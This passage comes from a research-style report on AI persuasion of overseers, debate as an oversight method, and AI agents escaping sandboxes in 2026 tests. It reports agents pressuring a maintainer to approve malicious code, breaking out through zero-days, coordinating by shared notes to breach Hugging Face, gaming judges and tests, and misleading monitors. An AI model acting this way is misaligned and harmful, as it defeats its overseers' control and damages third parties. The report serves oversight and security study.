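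Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked much better. Elite debaters had written about 54 words per message in 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the team held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

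The restriction changed speed and length together, so we can't tell from it which mattered more. But the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of accurate claims alone predicted persuasiveness less well. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were misleading them. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and participants' feeling that the persuader had lied was 0.05.

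The chat software may have exaggerated the AI's lead. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply, both of which a canvasser with a file of stock answers could normally do.

### Why size explains so little

AI's ability to say more than people helps explain why it only matched them in 2024 but beat experts two years later. In the study of single messages, both people and models wrote about 200 words, so a fast model couldn't say more than a person. Conversations removed that limit. When the expert study imposed a similar limit, the AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared.

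Other research fits this account. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a 2025 review of seven studies in which AI was, on average, about as persuasive as people. Results varied widely, mostly depending on the model, the topic and whether the AI wrote one message or held a conversation.

Size probably matters most while a model is still learning to argue coherently. After that, post-training and instructions largely determine how many claims it makes, and its speed lets it make more than a person can. Models have clearly become more persuasive, but comparing the studies' results doesn't show how quickly, because the studies used different issues, formats and participants. A company that tracked only computing power would have missed the jump in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o.

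### From opinions to decisions at work

A change of opinion doesn't always lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI ask UK adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Of the approaches the AI used, arguing with information changed opinions most but raised signing least, though still by 16.2 points. Signing rose mainly among people who already supported the cause, whereas opinions moved most among those who didn't.

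Approving a payment is an action, like signing a petition, so studies of opinion may be a poor guide to which arguments would work on a manager. If the petition results carry over, an AI might more easily hurry a manager already inclined to approve than convert a sceptic. They may not carry over, however, because signing a petition carries little risk and a manager may have to answer for the payment.

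Outside paid studies, the main obstacle to AI persuasion has been getting people to discuss the subject with the AI. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. The subject never came up for 40% of people with the persuasive chatbot, even after the team added features that encouraged talk about the economy.

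Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, likewise doubts that AI out-persuades professionals outside the lab. But getting someone to engage with the subject is much less of an obstacle at work. An assistant that asks for permission to change a database raises the subject itself, and the reviewer's job is to read the request.

The fading of AI's persuasive effect also matters less at work than in politics. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the expert study again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign seeking votes next year would lose most of what it gained, but a workplace approval takes effect the same day, and the payment may have gone through by the time the reviewer has second thoughts.

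Other features of work favour the reviewer. Participants in these studies discussed public policy with a stranger, often on questions with no agreed answer, and had no professional responsibility for the outcome. A code reviewer can run the program, ask a colleague or refuse to continue the conversation. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, but an employer can't infer from that figure how often a reviewer would approve a harmful change after checking it.

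## Persuasion of the people who oversee AI

An overseer is the person or AI system that checks another system's work and can reject it. People worried about AIs persuading their overseers long before any AI could try. One early idea was to keep a dangerous AI in a "box", a sealed computer that could exchange only text with the people in charge. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected that a sufficiently intelligent AI would persuade someone to let it out. When people replied that no words could make them do that, he offered to play the AI himself.

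### The AI-box experiments

Each game took place in a private text chat and lasted at least two hours. Yudkowsky promised to pay the other player, the gatekeeper, $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the AI stayed in the box. Both gatekeepers let him out. By his own account, he later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

The games prove very little, and Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". A person played the part of the AI. The players agreed to reveal only the outcome, so nobody else can tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to a good argument, tiredness or curiosity. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins in five games would fit any true success rate from about 15% to 95%. At most, the games suggest that feeling certain you can't be persuaded is not much protection.

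After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote rules for future players. Gatekeepers may not ask friends for advice or stop talking before the time is up. If they test something the AI has given them, the person playing the AI decides what the test shows. These rules suit a contest of wills, but they remove most of the protections a real overseer has.

### The overseer's position

Unlike most participants in political persuasion studies, an overseer at work has to answer for her decisions and usually has training and records to draw on. She can also refuse without winning the argument.

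Overseers are often short of time. An overseer who has to clear 60 requests in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. Many also depend on the system's own account of what it did and why, which is a poor check on that system.

People are bad at noticing that an adviser is unreliable unless they get outside feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss a series of reasoning questions with an AI assistant. Some assistants had always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation went on to trust the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded people 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. An overseer who soon finds out when they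 have approved something bad can therefore learn to be wary, but one who reviews an AI's research summaries may never find out.

Outside information doesn't always help people judge a model's answers, because they tend to use it to confirm what they already believe. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people who researched GPT-4's answers online to check them became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. In a separate experiment, people read arguments for both possible answers before they talked to the model. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

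Reviewers also find it hard to improve on a system that is usually right. Suppose a system gets 950 of 1,000 tasks right, and its reviewer catches 60% of the errors but also rejects 5% of the good work. She rejects 30 bad results and about 48 good ones. Her decisions are right 93% of the time, compared with 95% if she had approved everything. The review may still be worthwhile, since it cuts bad approvals from 50 to 20. But a reviewer who learns that most of her objections were mistaken will probably start to object less.

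### Training on human approval

Training might unintentionally make a system better at convincing its reviewers. Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the assistant learns to write answers that get high predicted ratings. If raters can't always tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct, this training rewards both.

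Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on small models with 7 billion parameters. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers as correct.

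| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted human judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted general human preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Many of the faulty programs passed every test the students wrote.

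Later work has weakened this finding. A review published by ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training software. The software cut the passages so short that, for 86% to 88% of the questions, the assistant couldn't have worked out the answer. The model that predicted the ratings wasn't given the passage. The assistant therefore had little chance of being right and got no extra reward when it was, so it could improve its score only by sounding right.

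The reviewers fixed these faults in one of the three settings and switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the assistant no longer gained higher ratings while becoming less accurate. That problem also disappeared when they used the newer model with the original faults, so the original result may have depended partly on the old model. Wen and colleagues told the reviewers that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters also work with limited information.

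The reviewers didn't repeat the experiment with human judges, and they agree that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The 2024 figures are best read as showing what can happen when a system can earn approval but has no practical way to earn it by being correct. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the system's wrong answers misled people far less often. Developers can do the same only when someone can readily check the answers.

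### A second model as adviser

A second model could also help an overseer by watching for manipulation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 120 people. Each participant talked to an AI assistant in four scenarios, which involved hiring a candidate, giving a coding agent access to files, choosing a business strategy and investing in a fund. In two of the four, chosen at random, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as steering the participant towards a poor fund that paid the broker a high fee.

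Some participants also had a "warden", a weaker model that read the conversation and could send them private warnings. The warden could not block messages or see the assistant's private reasoning.

Decisions made with an adversarial assistant matched its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. This drop is good evidence that the warden helped, but 65.4% isn't the share of decisions that the assistant changed, because some people might have chosen the worse option anyway. The drop was between 38 and 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios, but only 19 points in the hiring scenario, which could have been chance.

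The warden also raised false alarms. When the assistant was honest, adding the warden reduced the share of good decisions by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring scenario, for example, it too often flagged normal discussion of candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation.

Whether this cost is worth paying depends on how common manipulation is. Let p be the share of conversations in which the assistant is adversarial. If a manipulated decision does as much harm as one spoiled by a false alarm, the warden breaks even when

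35p = 8.6(1 − p),

which gives a p of about 20%. Few workplaces are likely to face that much manipulation. But if a manipulated decision does 100 times as much harm, the warden is worth having even when only one conversation in 400 is adversarial.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which AI models replaced the human participants. In tests that varied the warden's strength, adversaries achieved their hidden goals 34.7% of the time with no warden. A warden no more capable than the model it was protecting reduced this to 13.5%, almost as low as the 10.8% with a warden as capable as the adversary. Much of the benefit may come from having any second opinion, since instructing the target to be sceptical worked about as well as some wardens.

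These results may not carry over to people, because individual models were poor predictors of what the human participants decided. The adversaries also had no specific training in getting past a warden. Training for the specific task helped attackers defeat text watermarks much more than general ability did.

### An attempt on a real reviewer

In July 2026, an AI agent put pressure on a real reviewer although nobody had told it to. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs that tested the cybersecurity skills of seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

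In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and pressed one of the project's human maintainers to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not a sandbox escape. It had also turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and both changes made the conditions unlike those of ordinary use. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

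Persuasion studies measure how often an attempt succeeds, but researchers normally tell their models to persuade, so the studies can't show how often a model would try unprompted. The incident shows that a model can try unprompted, but ten runs out of 122, under such unusual conditions, are weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere.

The maintainer's refusal is encouraging. Unlike a gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's game, the maintainer could examine the code and was free to stop talking. A member of the public who suspected the code also opened it safely in an isolated environment. But AISI judged that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on people staying alert. No technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

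AISI is adding monitoring that can block such actions as they happen. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to test capable agents safely.

### How debate could use persuasive skill

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is designed to make use of the persuasion that wardens and alert reviewers try to resist. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, which can be a person or a weaker model. Developers could use the verdicts to check a system's answers or to train it.

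An invented example shows why a second speaker matters. Suppose a judge who sees only the evidence has odds of 3 to 1 of choosing the correct answer, and a skilled speaker multiplies the odds in favour of its own side by 9. A single adviser who argues for the correct answer raises the odds to 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. One who argues for the wrong answer lowers them to 3 to 9, or 25%. If the single adviser is equally likely to argue for either side, the judge is right about 61% of the time, compared with 75% with no adviser. If the multiplier is 90, the figure falls to 51%, barely better than guessing.

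When two equally skilled speakers oppose each other, the effects of their skill cancel out, so the judge is right 75% of the time however persuasive they are. For debate to do better than that, skill has to help the speaker with the correct answer more than it helps the opponent. It might, because a good debater can expose a real error, while the opponent has to invent one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy further. But Recchia and colleagues note that with a single adviser, judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so were right less often.

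In earlier studies of debate, the debaters could reveal evidence from a text that the judge could not see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrank when the judge could see the text too. Some of the benefit therefore came from the debaters finding evidence rather than helping the judge weigh it.

### Tests with human and AI judges

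Recent tests with human judges mostly favour debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters. About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left more than four in ten judgements wrong. A single adviser made no significant difference. Groups of people who took a weighted vote reached 65.3%.

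AI judges benefited less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could have been due to chance. The inconsistency matters because developers would like to use AI judges for most training, as people are too slow and expensive to judge every answer.

The evidence that truth has an advantage in argument is also mixed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) supports the idea, at least for debaters whose beliefs are correct. But Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth made assistants more persuasive only when participants were already confident in their own answers. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss a case. When the judges were similar, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer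 corrected it. The opposite happened in more varied panels.

Elasky and colleagues suggest why results with AI judges have been mixed. They had one model solve programming and logic problems, a critic assess each solution, and a weaker judge decide whether it was correct. Debate clearly helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, and had no measurable effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

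A developer could check both conditions before relying on debate. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds added no measurable improvement. The simplest useful form of debate may therefore be a second model that raises objections and a judge who checks them.

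*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that adversarial persuasion demands too much of weak judges. It proposes that AI systems instead work together to reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify. This raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average.

### Training with debate

Training is a harder test, because a model that repeatedly practises against the same judge can learn the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge whose verdicts determined the reward. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

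Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell, as it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Wen and colleagues had reported the same pattern, but here the judge could read the whole question. Because the judge was an AI, the result doesn't show that people would have accepted the same solutions.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which was rewarded more when the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy no longer declined. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

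The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments with no word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the debaters. They also describe a study by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

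Limiting critiques to 150 words solved the problem in Kenton and colleagues' tests. A limit on length and speed also removed AI's lead over expert human debaters in political conversations. But a short critique may leave out an explanation the judge needs, and this drawback is likely to grow as the work under review gets more complicated.

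## Coding skill and sandboxes

If a reviewer misses a harmful action, a sandbox may still limit the damage. AI agents carry out tasks by running commands and editing files, and developers run them inside these isolated environments so that the agents' mistakes don't affect anything outside. But developers are also training models to find and repair software flaws, and a model that is good at this can find flaws in its own sandbox.

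### What a sandbox isolates

A container limits what a program can see and change. The program gets its own files and can't see other programs, but it shares a kernel with them. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and devices. Containers start quickly and use few resources, so much of the open-source software for running agents relies on them. The kernel enforces the container's limits, but kernels are so large and complicated that people keep finding flaws in them.

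A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor divides the real hardware among the virtual machines. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the real computer.

Network restrictions control which other computers a program can contact. They matter even when a container is secure, because a program with an internet connection can attack a website from inside it. Agents often need to download software packages, so developers usually let them contact a few approved services. Each of those services becomes part of the barrier, because an agent that takes control of one may be able to use its connections.

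All three barriers also depend on correct configuration. An administrator can give a container more permissions than it needs, leave a password where the program can read it, or forget to turn off the internet connection. The program can then get out even though the sandbox software works as written.

### SandboxEscapeBench

In March 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute released SandboxEscapeBench, which tests how well agents can break out of containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 scenarios, each with a deliberate weakness. Four weaknesses are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight are in the software that runs each container or in its settings, and six are in the kernel.

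The team put each container inside a virtual machine and hid secret text in the virtual machine's files. An agent succeeded if it reported the text, which it could read only by leaving the container. An agent that escaped was still inside the virtual machine, so the escape did no harm. Agents knew their task was to escape but not which weakness the container had.

Each model attempted each scenario five times. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded. The last four figures were calculated from the number of failures. The token limit caps how much text an agent can read and write.

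| Model | Token limit per run | Successful escapes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | about 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | about 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | about 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | about 64% |

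The original results, in the first five rows, depended heavily on difficulty. Large models usually escaped from the easiest scenarios, which mostly involve configuration mistakes common in real systems and would take a security professional less than half an hour. At the middle level, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded 40% of the time. No model solved any scenario at the two hardest levels.

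About two months later, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with a limit 40 times as high, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once. In all 14 of its failed runs, the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the agent had crashed it during an attack. The team still counted these runs as failures because a crash in a real system would end the attempt and attract attention.

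Each tenfold increase in the number of tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. On the harder scenarios, the newer models' success rates eventually levelled off, but this was largely due to crashes, so it may not reflect a limit on the models' skill.

Many of the original runs cost about $1, so an attacker could afford to repeat them. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and attempts are independent, 45 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success, for about $45. A few failures are therefore weak evidence that a sandbox will hold. A model that fails all five runs at a scenario could still have a true success rate of 40%, since a model with that rate would fail all five about 8% of the time.

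GPT-5.2 scored much lower than the older GPT-5, but it is hard to tell whether it lacked skill or effort. The team suggests that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also stopped before it ran out of tokens in 92% of its failed runs, and nearly half of all its runs contained language that resembled a refusal, so some of its failures may reflect unwillingness.

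UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that every successful breakout used a flaw that was already public. This was largely because the team built the scenarios around known flaws, to keep the test the same over time, and removed other ways out when it found them. The result shows that models can use known flaws, but gives little evidence about whether they can find new ones.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

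In July 2026, OpenAI's models used new flaws they had found to escape a sandbox (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can turn software flaws into working attacks, with some of the models' usual safeguards turned off. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages through an internal OpenAI service. They got out through a zero-day in that service, a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers.

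According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the incident had begun weeks earlier, in May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents found the note and started leaving their own. In June, agents used another previously unknown flaw to gain administrator access to the service.

OpenAI closed that flaw on 5 and 6 July and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way to reach the internet. The next day, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, so the agent went through the package service instead.

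Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. An internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it.

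After the July incident, a lack of known flaws is no longer a good reason to consider a sandbox safe. In April, the security company Penligent had already relayed Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview had found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, and had combined four flaws to escape a browser's sandboxes. The July incident went further because agents broke out of a working test environment without being asked to.

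Sharing notes made the agents much more dangerous than any one of them would have been alone. If only one run in 10,000 finds a way out of the sandbox, the chance that at least one of 20,000 runs succeeds is about 86%. With shared notes, that discovery helps every agent that reads the board, not just the one that made it.

Impossible tasks also contributed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's marking software would also check how they had got it.

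### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's models also attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, but they didn't have to break out of a sandbox first. Anthropic describes four such incidents, each in a test built by an outside partner. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most software written in the Python language. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
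- **Claude Opus 4.7** found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded the company's user data and deleted an account.
- **An internal research model** broke into outside accounts after wrongly concluding that it was using a copy of the internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but usually carried on when Anthropic reran that part of the test.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its task impossible and tried to stop, but a fault in the testing software kept it running. It later broke into a third party's computer.

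Agents defeated a barrier in OpenAI's incident, but no barrier was in place in Anthropic's, so a much less skilled model could also have used the open connection. Anthropic's incidents therefore provide almost no evidence about how well its models can escape from a sandbox. Once outside, the models relied on common weaknesses such as poor passwords and used no zero-day vulnerabilities, according to the security company Sophos.

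The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Checking the connection before each test could have revealed the mistake. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but ordinary testing can easily miss an unknown flaw. Better models are more likely to exploit such a flaw, but they don't make an administrator more likely to leave a connection open.

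Many real cases fall between the two. The easiest scenarios in SandboxEscapeBench involve configuration mistakes, but the agent still has to notice the mistake and work out how to use it. As models improve, they can exploit smaller mistakes. In OpenAI's incident, the company had also given some access too freely, since the agents wrote their first notes with a password it had provided. The UK institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, but no longer does so by default in cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

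Finding an open connection afterwards can also be hard. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

### Willingness and ability

SandboxEscapeBench tells agents to escape, so it mainly measures ability. To measure willingness, testers can give an agent a different task in a sandbox that is easy to escape and see whether it escapes.

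After the incidents, Anthropic compared its models using a cybersecurity test and a sandbox test. The cybersecurity test's only solution was outside the permitted area, on a simulated internet, and Anthropic counted severely harmful actions such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into somebody's system. The sandbox test used ordinary software work that an agent couldn't finish without probing or crossing the sandbox's boundary.

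| Model | Took a severely harmful action | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Willingness doesn't simply rise with ability. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 the most capable of these models, yet it never tried to leave the sandbox. Willingness also depends on the situation. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave more often than any other model but took severely harmful actions in only 27% of the cybersecurity test runs.

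The percentages may not reflect how often this would happen in real use, because an automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour. When the models took severely harmful actions, they had also correctly described all or part of the situation as fake.

Training can change what a model is willing to do while leaving most of its ability intact. Anthropic simulated a simple version of the Hugging Face attack, with flaws so easy to exploit that skill hardly mattered. None of its normal models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in conditions that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common during training that contributed to its research model.

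Instructions can make a large difference too. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company's website 69% of the time. This fell to 23% when a notice on the site prohibited access, and to zero when the user's instructions prohibited it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its model was more than 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of a normal product.

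Anthropic's newer models are better at finding flaws and less likely to misuse weak sandboxes. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in a separate test, Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) notes that this improvement was measured in controlled tests.

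Even recent models often reach outside a weak sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) tested Claude models on routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, where something outside would help. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they behaved badly afterwards far less often than earlier models. The 3.1% figure may be lower because it counts how often models used what was outside, rather than how often they reached it. Simple measures, such as telling the model the sandbox's rules and giving it a way to report weaknesses, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%.

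A developer still can't rely only on a model's unwillingness to escape. If a model tried to escape in one of every 1,000 tasks, a company that ran a million tasks would see about 1,000 attempts. People can also use other developers' models for attacks, and OpenAI expects many of these models, including open-source ones, to be similarly capable soon.

### Finding and repairing flaws first

Defenders can use the same skill to repair a flaw before an attacker finds it. Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026) reports that Mythos-class models helped find 271 security flaws in the Firefox web browser, some of them up to 20 years old.

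Newer models find more software flaws. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws in Anthropic's test, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Some of those flaws might have been in the models' training data, so results on current software are more informative. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said that each round of repairs had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in Mozilla's searches, so the repairs had not removed all the flaws.

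A defender who searches for flaws with the best available model can hope to find most of what an attacker with the same model would find, but will miss more with a weaker model. One security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found. Willison, a software developer, argues that the Hugging Face incident shows how unequal access to strong models harms defenders. Hugging Face investigated the attack with its own open-source models, and OpenAI gave it special access to stronger ones only afterwards.

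Anthropic has been widening access to its strongest models. In April it offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. By August more companies could use Mythos 5 to scan their code, although *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that a person had to review the results. General users get Fable 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, but with stronger safeguards against misuse.

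Finding flaws quickly protects people only once somebody repairs them. Penligent reports that, as of April, more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found still had no patch. Somebody has to confirm each flaw, write a patch and check that it doesn't break anything else, and then users have to install it. If a model finds 100 flaws a week and maintainers can repair 20, the backlog grows by 80 every week.

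Systems are particularly at risk between the release of a patch and its installation, because attackers can learn from the patch that the old version has a flaw, and often roughly where it is. When Marchand and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 what kind of flaw a container had, its success rate on hard scenarios roughly doubled, though the same hint made little difference to GPT-5. Slow installation therefore becomes more dangerous as models get better at using known flaws.

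### Changes to test environments

Since July, OpenAI has been rebuilding its research systems on the assumption that any single barrier may fail. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with one layer of network controls around each sandbox and another around the wider group of computers. Marchand and colleagues describe similar advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which is to treat a virtual machine as the minimum and put containers inside it. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach.

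Adding barriers helps most when they fail independently. If an agent can defeat each of two independent barriers one time in 100, it can defeat both one time in 10,000. But if both let it use the same package service, it may be able to defeat both through a single flaw in that service.

OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to search for weaknesses in its systems, so better models could also strengthen its sandboxes. It now monitors models' written reasoning in more of its training and testing. Its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. But staff also have to act on alerts. One team saw the message board and unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to the test and advised that it didn't need to stop. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity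 unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Anthropic has strengthened the environments in which it trains and tests models. Outside partners must meet new requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic also has new monitors that can block an escape attempt as it happens, and these reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents.

Another of its monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

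These precautions slow research. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August.

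## Recognising tests and behavioural safety testing

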